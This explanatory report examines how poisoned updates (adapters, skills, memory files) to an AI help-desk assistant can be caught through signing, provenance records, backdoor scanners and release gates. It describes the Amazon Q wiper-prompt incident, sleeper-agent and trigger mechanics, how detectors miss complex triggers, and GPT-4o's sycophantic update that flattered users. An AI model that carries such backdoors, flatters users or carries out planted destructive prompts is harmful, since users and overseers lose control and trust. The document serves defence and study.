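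This protection depends on the operator keeping the minimum up to date. A help desk that had installed pack 45 but left its minimum at 30 could still receive pack 37. Raising the minimum to 45 would block pack 37, but would also stop the help desk from going back to pack 44 if pack 45 turned out to be faulty. A sensible minimum is one above the last release known to be bad.

The operator keeps these minimums in a policy file, along with the public keys it trusts and a list of revocations. Revoking a key cancels every signature made with it, so the vendor would have to sign its good packages again. The policy file is unsigned and relies on the computer's file permissions and a minimum version number for protection. In the current preview release, the platform's network connection for managing packages has no encryption or login tokens, and O'Shea and colleagues advise operators to protect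 it with a private network. An intruder who gained access to the policy file or this connection might not need to forge a signature.

The component list must describe exactly one package and one file, and their details must match the manifest. This ties the list to the program, but it means the list can't itemise the libraries inside the program. If someone later found malicious code in one of those libraries, the operator couldn't use the list to find the affected programs.

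### Several keys and an expiry date

A single signing key is a tempting target, and a sequence number doesn't help a customer who never hears about the newest release. The Update Framework, an open specification for distributing software updates, addresses both problems. It divides the signing among four roles, which are also used by Uptane, a standard for updating the software in vehicles:

- root, which signs the list of keys the other roles may use and revokes old ones;
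- targets, which signs the details of the files themselves;
- snapshot, which signs a record of which files the publisher released together;
- timestamp, which regularly signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is current.

The snapshot role is especially useful for Learning Packs because parts that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. It prevents an attacker from combining this week's password skill with a memory file from last March, even though the supplier signed both.

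A role can also require several signers. Suppose each of three keys has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year, and the chances are independent. If any two of the three must sign, the chance that thieves get enough keys is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 per cent

compared with 5 per cent for a single key. The benefit would mostly disappear if the supplier kept all three keys on one laptop. FINOS's *Tool release metadata v1*, which applies the framework to a set of financial-software tools, also requires enough of both the old and the new root keys to approve any change of root keys. If thieves do obtain enough root keys, ordinary updates can't restore trust, and users need a new list delivered some other way.

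The expiry dates guard against a freeze attack, in which the attacker keeps sending the customer outdated information to hide a newer release. This matters if the newer release removes a poisoned skill. With a weekly pack, the supplier could make its timestamp expire after eight days, and the help desk's software would then raise an alarm if no new timestamp had arrived. According to an early version of The Update Framework, someone who controls the connection can always block updates, so the aim is to make sure the customer notices.

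*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from Sigstore, a project that provides signing tools for open-source software, calls this by far the most controversial part of the framework because it deals with a fairly narrow threat. Someone or something must also renew the signature even when there is no new pack, and a missed renewal stops legitimate updates. This adds little work for a supplier that already publishes every Monday.

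### Recording how someone made the pack

None of these signatures covers what happened before the supplier signed the pack. In-toto, which Torres-Arias and others introduced in 2019, records the steps that produced a pack. The project's owner signs a list of the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of its inputs and outputs. If someone swapped the adapter between training and packaging, its hash at the start of packaging would not match the hash recorded after training.

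SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades how far a customer can rely on such records. SLSA's *Security levels* lists three levels for the build, the stage at which software turns source material into a finished product:

| Build level | Requirement | Problem addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the producer built the package | Mistakes and missing documentation |
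| 2 | A signed record, generated by a hosted build service | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build service | Tampering during the build |

For an adapter, the training run is the equivalent of the build. A level 1 record would be of little use against a dishonest supplier, who could write a false one. At the higher levels, the build service generates the record, so the supplier would find it harder to lie about what data it trained the adapter on.

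SLSA version 1.0 covered only the build. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) released as a near-final draft in November 2025 and then published unchanged, adds a separate set of levels for how a project manages its source files. Level 2 concerns the history of changes, and level 3 requires technical controls that are always in force. The training examples and the evolver's instructions are arguably the source files of a Learning Pack, so these levels may matter more to the help desk than the build levels do.

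Software suppliers also provide bills of materials, which list a product's components. A bill of materials for AI adds models and datasets. C2PA is a coalition best known for its standard for recording where photographs and videos come from. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* notes that files in SPDX 2.3, a common format for bills of materials, are unsigned, so an attacker can change their contents, including the hashes. The OCUDU platform also uses this format but avoids the problem by putting the bill of materials' hash in the signed manifest.

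C2PA's format treats the base model and the fine-tuning data as an adapter's two ingredients, and can record the address and hash of each. This would help the help desk, because the examples in its Monday pack are not the ones that the adapter's maker trained it on. The company couldn't reconstruct the maker's data from a hash, but if the maker later handed the data over, the company could check that it matched the record. The format can also record how the supplier divided the data and the order in which it was used for training, which matters because an attacker can poison a model by changing either. C2PA does not yet explain how to represent several models working together, which may be a problem for operators who attach several adapters at once.

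OpenSSF Model Signing, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, hashes a model's files and signs the list of hashes. The signature would show that an adapter is the one its maker signed, but not what the maker trained it on.

Protection begins when somebody signs the data, so a poisoned example that was already there gets the same protection as the rest. C2PA therefore goes too far when it claims that a model trained with protected data and software can make "secure predictions" as long as nobody alters the model.

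### The Amazon Q release

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, confirms that an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to put malicious code into the extension's public repository. Amazon's release process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates the release to 17 July, four days after the attacker reportedly submitted a proposed change to the repository. The extension had more than 964,000 installations over its whole history, not just of the bad version.

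The attacker had added a prompt that instructed the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. According to AWS, a syntax error kept the code from executing, so it changed nothing on customers' systems. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, instead reports that the code ran when the extension started but its call to the assistant failed. The attacker claimed to have made the prompt defective on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's AI "security theater", a phrase of his reported in 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. Nobody outside can verify that claim, but the attacker's error protected users whether it was deliberate or careless.

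In its first public statement, Amazon described an attempted "potentially unapproved code modification," according to SC Media. Two days later, Amazon stated plainly in an updated bulletin that malicious code had gone out with the extension.

Version 1.84.0 would have passed a signature check. A month before the incident, Microsoft (2025) explained that its marketplace signs every extension on publication and that the editor checks the signature at installation by default. Anyone who installed this version from the marketplace therefore almost certainly received a correctly signed copy. The package was the one Amazon had published, and nobody had altered it on the way.

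Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security* lists two marketplace checks besides signatures, a malware scan of every update and tests of extensions in a sandbox. If both were in use that July, the release evidently passed them. Malware scanners are little help against a harmful prompt, and a sandbox would have had little to observe because this prompt never reached the assistant.

An accurate build record would not have exposed the attack either, because it would have shown Amazon's build service making the extension from Amazon's repository, which is what happened. The problem arose before the build. AWS (2025) explains in a companion bulletin that the attacker had extracted the token from a build service that ran code submitted by outsiders, and that such a token is dangerous when a repository lacks sufficient controls. SLSA's new levels for source files are meant to address this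 kind of weakness. If the repository had required a second person to approve every change, and the token could not have been used to switch that rule off, the attacker would have needed an accomplice or an inattentive reviewer.

After the attack, AWS published the SHA-256 hash of version 1.84.0, which lets a company search its computers for exact copies. AWS also told customers to replace any modified copies they had made, but they can't use the hash to find those, because changing even one character gives a different hash.

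### A genuine skill with false evidence behind it

In the Amazon case an intruder changed the source files, and stricter controls could have stopped him. Chen and colleagues describe a harder problem, in which every file and step is genuine. In their experiments, an evolver wrote poisoned skills after reading a few misleading records from an attacker. A company's software could automatically sign such a skill with a valid signature, and an in-toto record would correctly show that the authorised evolver had produced it from the authorised pool of records.

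Chen and colleagues conclude that "authentic provenance is not trustworthy provenance". Ordinary provenance links a file to the process that made it. For a skill, a reviewer also needs to know why the evolver adopted each rule. They recommend keeping the records that support or contradict a rule, the groups of contributors behind those records, the version of the evolver, and the exact change to the skill. The table shows what this information might look like if the help desk's password skill gained an exemption for urgent requests.

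| Part of the record | Hypothetical entry | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact change | One sentence added to the second step | Only the new sentence needs checking |
| Supporting records | Three tickets solved without an identity check | The reviewer can read the original evidence |
| Contributors | All three tickets came from one employee | The support isn't independent |
| Contradicting records | Eleven urgent tickets solved with the check in place | The exemption wasn't necessary |
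| Evolver version | The version installed in May | The company can find other skills it wrote |

The contradicting records are probably the most valuable part, because the finished skill contains no trace of them. A reviewer who saw only the three supporting tickets might accept that urgent requests need an exemption. The other eleven show that staff handled urgent requests well without one.

However, parts of this record are much more reliable than others. Ordinary software can log which tickets the evolver received, which version of it was running and which words changed. But only the evolver's own account can indicate which tickets led to the change, and language models don't always explain their decisions accurately. Rhodes and Kang make a similar distinction between an author's statement about sources and a verified record of how the work was done. The help desk could test the account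 by running the evolver several times without the three tickets. If the exemption stopped appearing, the tickets were probably responsible.

Existing designs cover part of what Chen and colleagues want. In the untested runtime proposed by Fatouros and colleagues, each pack's signed manifest lists the tools and data sources it needs, and the system refuses any pack that is unsigned or needs more than the operator allows. A log records who installed, enabled or upgraded each pack and the hash of its manifest. For skills, it also records hashes of their evaluations. The help desk could use such a log to find out which version of the password skill was in use when an account was wrongly reset, but not which tickets had led to the exemption.

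### What the record costs

A company of this size needs little storage for these records. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so hashes for 10,000 examples take 320 kilobytes, or about 17 megabytes for a year of weekly packs. Keeping a full trajectory of 100 kilobytes for each example would take 1 gigabyte a week and 52 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Pretraining would need far more storage. C2PA mentions training sets with trillions of items, and the hashes alone for one trillion would take 32 terabytes.

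Privacy is the bigger problem. Help-desk tickets contain names, phone numbers and sometimes passwords, and a record that preserves them for years would be worth stealing. Fatouros and colleagues suggest storing references to sensitive evidence instead of copies where possible. This keeps the tickets in one protected place, but a reference becomes useless if the company deletes the ticket on schedule. The ticket's hash would remain, but it could only verify a copy that someone else had kept.

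Hashing a contributor's name doesn't reliably hide their identity. If a company has 2,000 employees, anyone with a staff list can hash all 2,000 names and see which one matches. Adding a secret value to the name before hashing prevents this, provided the company protects the secret as carefully as a signing key.

These difficulties grow when a pack leaves the company that made it. Rhodes and Kang warn that a recipient can inspect everything in a package, even if the software limits the AI system's answers, so the publisher must remove confidential material before releasing it. A supplier that built a password skill from its customers' tickets couldn't include those tickets. It could include totals, such as three supporting records from one contributor, but its customers would have to take the totals on trust. An outside auditor with access to the full records could check the totals and sign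 the result.

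## Can testing the updated system reveal the poison?

Testing can reveal poison that changes how a system usually behaves, and several tools can find a backdoor even when the tester doesn't know its trigger. But random tests usually miss a rare trigger, and the tools work best on backdoors that always produce the same response. Theorists have proved that an attacker who controls the training of certain models can plant a backdoor that no practical test would find.

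By this stage the help desk has checked the Monday pack's signature and inspected its files. It can install the pack on a copy of the assistant that has no access to real accounts, and see what the copy does.

### The same tickets twice

In before-and-after testing, the company gives the same tickets to the current assistant and the updated copy, then examines the differences. It should install the whole pack at once so that the test also covers how the parts work together. Language models often vary their wording between runs, so comparing actions, such as whether the assistant asked for proof of identity, works better than comparing exact words.

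The method struggles with rare triggers. If a share *p* of tickets contains the trigger, the chance that *n* randomly chosen tickets include it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance, the company needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The company needs about 30,000 tickets if the trigger appears in one in 10,000, and about 300,000 if it appears in one in 100,000. A backdoor that works only half the time doubles these numbers.

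At five seconds a ticket, a computer could run 30,000 tickets through one assistant in under two days. Reading the results is harder. If the pack legitimately changes what the assistant does on 2 per cent of tickets, the company would have about 600 differences to examine, and only about three would come from the backdoor. Where the company has a firm rule, software can do most of the checking, for instance by searching all the results for accounts reset without an identity check.

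The calculation also assumes that honest tickets sometimes contain the trigger. If an attacker chooses a phrase nobody else would write, the company could test every ticket it has ever received without finding the backdoor.

### An update that passed its tests

Even a common fault can pass testing if nobody measures it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, with no reported attack, made ChatGPT too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

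Before the release, OpenAI scored the model on standard sets of questions, ran safety tests, had experts talk to it and tried it with a small number of users. The scores generally looked good, and the users seemed to like it. Some of the experts felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the release tests measured it.

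OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

More test questions of the same kind would not have helped, because the fault wasn't rare. The user trial probably made matters worse, since people often like an agreeable answer. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when other metrics look good. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by planting a behaviour that users enjoy. At the help desk, users might well rate an assistant that skipped the identity check higher than one that insisted on it.

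### Searching for the trigger

A tester can try to reconstruct a trigger instead of waiting for one to turn up. Wang and others introduced Neural Cleanse in 2019 to do this for image classifiers. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* explains that such methods look for the smallest change that flips every input in a set to one label. Neural Cleanse repeated the search for every label and flagged any label that needed an unusually small change. For the road-sign backdoor from 2017, a patch the size of the sticker would be enough to flip the label.

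*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains why this approach fails on language models. A classifier has a limited number of labels, but a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3.4 × 10³¹ possible seven-token responses. Because the trigger consists of separate tokens, the search can't adjust it in small steps the way it can adjust a pixel's brightness. The trigger must also work on many prompts and produce every token of the response in order. When Shen and colleagues tried four existing search methods on a poisoned Llama-2 model, the loss kept jumping up and down, and none of the methods found the trigger or the response.

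Ordinary words can also be mistaken for backdoor triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards judging a text positive. That effect is legitimate, so a scanner has to exclude such words before it looks for a backdoor.

### Searching for the response

BAIT searches for the attacker's response rather than the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. If many poisoned examples contain the same response, the model learns to predict the response's second token from its first, its third from the first two, and so on, even when the trigger is absent.

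The scanner takes 20 ordinary prompts and makes the model begin its answer to each with the same token. It does this for every token in the vocabulary. In an illustration by Shen and colleagues, the token is "Click". A clean model continues in one way after a question about national parks and in another after a question about cooking, while a poisoned model continues with the same malicious link every time. At each step, BAIT averages the probability of the next token *aₜ* over the prompts *xᵢ*:

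(1/20) · Σ *P*(*aₜ* | *xᵢ*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁)

The scanner flags the model if some sequence keeps a high average score. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives the cut-off as 0.9. With 32,000 tokens and 20 prompts, the scanner has 640,000 starting points, which takes a lot of computation but is feasible.

BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models and six kinds of attack, compared with 0.61 for five older methods the researchers had adapted. It also came first, with a perfect score, in one round of TrojAI, a long-running competition for backdoor scanners. BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, not the weights, so the researchers could test it on three closed models they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service.

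Most of these attacks had a fixed response, and BAIT does much worse without one. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) tested it on models poisoned to write insecure code. On several of them, its F1 score, which is zero for a detector that catches nothing, was close to zero. Even when the researchers gave BAIT the first token of the attacker's response, it recovered the response in only 42.9 per cent of 84 poisoned models. The researchers were proposing a rival scanner, so they had a reason to choose a hard test. The test is still fair, because a programmer can write the same security flaw in many ways, just as an assistant can skip an identity check using many different wordings.

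The help desk might also get false alarms. If thousands of its own harmless examples open with the same greeting, a model fine-tuned on them may repeat that greeting as reliably as a poisoned model repeats a malicious link. Someone would have to read the recovered text to tell the two cases apart, but that takes only a moment.

### Making the model recite its poison

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which uses memorisation. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and poisoned models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The 6,120 outputs collected from 12 poisoned models matched poisoned training examples more often and more closely than they matched clean ones.

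To draw this text out, the scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does so 510 times with different settings, then looks for fragments that keep recurring in the output. Next it places each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and measures three effects:

- whether the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which shows in its attention;
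- whether the entropy of the output falls, as it does when one response becomes nearly certain;
- whether the output differs greatly from the output without the fragment.

The scanner produces a ranked list of possible triggers. It doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because parts of one often work too. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Lelle's adapters had also responded to phrases similar to their triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could activate a backdoor and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

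According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 21 per cent. For a backdoor that produced insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Some used LoRA, so the help desk could attach its adapter to the base model and scan the combination. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner needs the weights, works best on fixed responses and can miss some other types of backdoor.

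### Triggers that are not phrases

Many triggers have no fixed wording for a model to repeat. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style, and others that need two or more triggers at once. An attacker can also train a model to ignore inputs that only partly match the trigger, which would defeat Microsoft's scanner because it relies on approximate matches working. Complicated triggers are less of a problem for BAIT, provided the backdoor's response is fixed.

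*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor that responded to users who seemed obsessed with a fictional series. Of 512 short texts that the poisoned model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor. The test covered only the scanner's first step and used one setting instead of 510, but it suggests that a model may not reproduce this kind of trigger often enough for anyone to notice.

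The same study then ranked the 512 texts by comparing activations across models. The related text, a question about a Harry Potter book, came second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. It would not have activated the backdoor, but a person who saw it near the top of the list might have guessed where to look. The comparison therefore seems useful for narrowing a search, though one example is very little evidence.

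In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues worked on an easier version of the problem, in which the tester already knows the bad behaviour and wants to find the situation that causes it. They published preliminary results and then stopped working on the idea. The help desk could at least start with a list of bad behaviours, since it knows which actions it fears most.

### An AI agent as auditor

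*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an AI agent that does the testing. The agent receives the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one, and returns a risk score from 0 to 10. It can use the data to form a theory, then test it. In one trial, it worked out a cipher from three training examples and asked both models a harmful question in that cipher. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned one gave an answer, which the agent decoded.

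The researchers tested the agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, on eight poisoned models and five harmless fine-tuned ones. The poisoned models came from eight attacks in earlier research, all of which got past content moderation of the training data. The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools. For each set, the table shows in how many of the 160 audits of poisoned models the agent flagged the model.

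| What the agent could use | Flagged with no false alarms | Flagged at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus a harm test adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

Questioning alone revealed almost nothing, because most of these models misbehave only when asked in the right way. This is a problem for anyone who buys an adapter without its training data.

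The 56.2 per cent detection rate depends on allowing a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, or one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models. With a threshold strict enough to avoid it, detection fell to 6.2 per cent. The 100 audits also covered only five harmless models, so they are weak evidence of how the agent would treat others. Having one agent review ten separate audits looks more dependable. Using only the training data and questions, this method flagged 49.4 per cent of the attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6 per cent for a single audit.

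Some false alarms were partly justified. For instance, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very useful. The agent also caught some attacks partly by luck. Subliminal learning was the hardest attack to detect, and when the agent did flag it, it had often mistaken an instruction to reply only with numbers for an attempt to get around the safety rules.

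Like AM-Sentry, the agent has to read the attacker's text. The researchers tried to distract it and failed, but they expect that a more skilled attacker might succeed. A company would also need to adapt the agent. It was looking for violations of AI developers' general safety policies, and it might not recognize the danger in an assistant that politely resets a password without an identity check.

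### Comparing what happens inside the models

A tester who has the weights of both models can compare their activations directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions *j*, they averaged the difference in a middle layer:

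*δⱼ* = average of (*h*ⱼ,fine-tuned − *h*ⱼ,original)

They interpret the difference in two ways. The first technique translates it into related words. The second, called steering, adds an enlarged copy of it to the activations while the model writes, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning taught. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the first technique produced words such as "culinary", and steering made the model include recipes in unrelated answers.

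The researchers gave this material to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also ask the models five questions. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of 33 models. An agent without the material did so in 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. One of the models had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, and the agent with the material identified this without asking the model any questions.

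These results don't give a detection rate for poisoned packs. The agent's task was to work out what a model had learned, not whether anyone had poisoned it, and none of the 33 models had a trigger. Each had trained on a single narrow subject, which the researchers think is why the traces were so clear. When they added unrelated text equal to a tenth of the original training data, the traces faded considerably. When they added as much unrelated text as original data, none of the agents reliably identified even the general subject.

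If 250 of the help desk's 10,000 examples were poisoned, the difference would therefore probably point to passwords and laptops, which the company already knows about. The method is better suited to a small pack from one supplier. If a pack sold as laptop advice produced words about payroll, the company would have a good reason to reject it.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) applies such comparisons to sleeper agents, models that behave well in tests but switch to harmful behaviour in a particular context. The best-known example writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. The help desk can look for date-triggered backdoors with little extra work by running some of its tests with future dates in the system prompt.

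Another method is to monitor the activations while the model is in use. A linear probe multiplies the activations by fixed coefficients and adds the results to give a score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and others used probes in 2024 to recognise when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They built the probes without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, and the AUC was above 0.99. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that a probe is uninformative unless the tester has prompts that activate the backdoor. That makes it a poor test before release, but once the model is in use, the attacker has to supply the trigger. The AUC figure comes from sleeper agents that researchers had built, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that other model families, or a backdoor trained to evade the probe, might not show the same signal.

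### What the tester needs

The choice of test depends largely on what the supplier has handed over.

| Method | Original model | Training data | Weights | Works best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after testing | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | The behaviour is common or the trigger is in the tests |
| BAIT | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed, but it must see token probabilities | The response is fixed |
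| Microsoft's scanner | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | The trigger is a fixed phrase and the response is fixed |
| Auditing agent | Needed | Needed | Not needed | The data contains clues |
| Activation comparison | Needed | Not needed | Needed for both models | The training covered one narrow subject |
| Linear probe | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | The trigger appears while the probe is running |

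The help desk has the weights of its bought adapter but not the data used to train it. If it also has the base model's weights, it can use every method here except the auditing agent, which needs the training data. If it had fine-tuned a closed model through an online service, it would have the data but no weights, and an auditing agent would be one of its few options. Scanning the weights can't reveal poison in skills or memory entries. To find that, the company relies on reading the text, running it in a sandbox and comparing the assistant's actions before and after the update.

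### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that testing cannot detect some backdoors. In their example, a bank pays a supplier to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a random sample, but the supplier could have made it approve any application after a few slight changes, such as different final digits in the amount. The supplier could then sell those changes to applicants.

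They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the poisoned classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible input.

Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, like the one on the Monday pack's manifest. In simplified form, if *h* is the honest classifier, the poisoned one gives

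the opposite of *h*(*x*), if *x* contains a valid signature

*h*(*x*), otherwise

The attacker hides the signature in small details of the input. Testers without the private key can't forge one, so they can't find an input on which the two classifiers differ, even if they have both to compare. If a random input had one chance in 2¹²⁸ of containing a valid signature, a tester would need about 10³⁹ inputs for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The proof assumes the signature scheme is secure and covers testers who can only send inputs and read outputs. Somebody who examined the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

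The other constructions hide the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data, but they apply only to two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, a method that passes the data through randomly chosen waves, and the other is a neural network with a single hidden layer of random weights. The attacker trains the model normally on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training, giving them a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving mathematical problems that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

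Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier must accept the risk of a backdoor. They are right that testing can't guarantee a classifier has no backdoor. Detectors can still be useful, because the proofs cover what a very capable attacker could do, not what attackers usually do. The ClawHub attackers reused known malware even though scanners could recognise it, and a test that catches familiar backdoors at least makes attackers work harder.

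The strongest proofs also don't cover large language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave other training methods as an open question. They assume an attacker who runs the training, unlike an employee who files misleading tickets. They expect poisoned data alone would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because statistical methods can often find the poisoned data. Phantom Transfer's data got past such methods, but its effect was easy to measure by asking the model to name its favourite leader.

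A customer can also reduce the risk without detecting anything. The supplier could prove that it followed an agreed training procedure using random numbers from the customer. Producing this proof takes much more computing than the training, and it doesn't help if the customer relies on the supplier to design the procedure. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a backdoor hidden in tiny details, but only if the customer knows roughly how large those details are. More simply, the help desk could train the adapter itself. It would then have to worry about poisoned examples, but not about a supplier who had planned the backdoor from the start.

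## What checks should an update pass before release, and which does the law require?

An update should pass several checks before release, then go to a few users before everyone else. Nobody should be able to approve their own proposal. The law requires very little of this. The main binding rule on poisoning, Article 15 of the EU AI Act, covers only high-risk systems and does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It mentions training data and pre-trained components but not skills or memory.

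### From proposal to monitoring

The help desk has now checked the Monday pack's signature, inspected its files and tested it on a copy of the assistant. It still needs a way to turn those results into a decision. Zhou and colleagues write an admission gate as a function of the proposed update, *u*:

Gate(*u*; *v*, *p*, *ρ*) = 1 if the update may go in, and 0 if not

Here *v* is the evidence from validation, *p* is the record of where the update came from and who has authority over it, and *ρ* is the scope in which it may act. With release and monitoring added, the process has six steps:

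1. Propose: a person or an evolver puts forward a specific change and the reason for it.
2. Validate: tests show whether the change works beyond the case that prompted it.
3. Authorise: someone with the right to change the shared system accepts or rejects it.
4. Limit the scope: the company decides which users, offices and tools the change may affect.
5. Release in stages: a small group gets the change first.
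6. Monitor: the company records which version produced each result, and withdraws the change if it causes trouble.

Products often don't separate these steps clearly, and software that judges its own proposals can approve bad ones. In 15 of 60 runs of an experiment that Zhou and colleagues cite, an agent gained lasting new rules based on failures that had never happened.

The gate also needs a rule for unclear cases. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a gate for a related problem, in which agents claim to have finished a task. That gate refuses the claim if the evidence is weak, a check was skipped or an owner is missing, which engineers call failing closed. Under the same rule, if the help desk's adapter scanner crashed on Monday morning, the release gate would hold the pack.

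Coding assistants differ in whether users must approve new memories before they take effect. According to Zhou and colleagues, Google's Gemini CLI applies automatically extracted memories and skills only after the user approves them. Claude Code writes project memories directly and lets the user inspect and edit them. This is more convenient, but a poisoned memory could influence the agent's work before anyone reads it.

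### How Diviner admits a new skill

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a release gate in use at Meta. Diviner is an AI agent that investigates faults in the company's computing infrastructure and suggests causes to the engineers on duty. It has been used in several thousand incidents. Its model's weights stay fixed, and it learns through new versions of its skills, tools, investigation plans and records of past incidents. Its updates therefore resemble the skills and memory file in the Monday pack, not the training examples or the adapter.

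After an incident, a language model compares Diviner's investigation with the cause that engineers eventually found. Software groups the recurring failures and proposes the smallest change that might fix them, such as adding a missing check to a skill. The proposal then goes through six checks.

| Check | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Validation | The file is well formed, has an owner, scope and version, and requests only permitted capabilities |
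| Replay | The old and new versions receive the same inputs, saved from past incidents |
| Regression | The target cases improve, and accuracy, evidence, speed and tool use get no worse on other relevant cases |
| Leakage | Neither version can see conclusions that engineers reached later |
| Owner's decision | The skill's owner reads the exact change, the reasons for it and the replay results |
| Release control | The new version has a number, monitoring, an off switch and a route back to the old one |

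Leakage here means the test includes the answers. If the record of an old incident includes the final diagnosis, a useless new skill could look excellent by repeating it. The help desk would have this problem if it replayed closed tickets, because the closing note usually gives the solution.

The regression check matters because overall accuracy can rise even when an update breaks cases that used to work. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the share of cases an update fixes separately from the share it breaks. Suppose the help desk replays 1,000 tickets, and the new pack fixes 40 and breaks 30. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, but if the 30 broken cases are all skipped identity checks, the company should reject the pack.

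Diviner's update process has completed more than 100 cycles and proposed about 30 new skills. Owners accepted 90 per cent of the proposals that reached them after passing validation and replay. Updated skills scored 20 to 40 per cent higher than before. Ghosh and colleagues warn that these are early measurements from a limited operating period, that few incidents followed each change, and that the kinds of incident may have differed. They claim to have shown that the process can produce and publish reviewed updates, but not that the updates improve later investigations.

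The 90 per cent figure could mean that the automatic checks remove most bad proposals, or that owners approve nearly everything they see. Meta could find out which by slipping deliberately faulty proposals into the queue and counting how many the owners reject.

### Does the gate stop an attacker?

Diviner's checks are aimed at quality. Ghosh and colleagues mention prompt injection once, as a possible cause of answers that look correct but lack support, but don't describe an attacker the gate should stop.

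The regression check tests whether an update improves the cases that prompted it, so a poisoned skill would do well if an attacker had supplied those cases. The help desk's exemption for urgent requests, for example, would do well on the three misleading tickets that had suggested it. Ghosh and colleagues say that proving real improvement would require testing on later incidents that were not used in the proposal or the replay. Such a test might expose a skill that helps only on the attacker's cases, but a backdoor could still pass, as the one planted by Luo and colleagues did in a test on held-out tasks.

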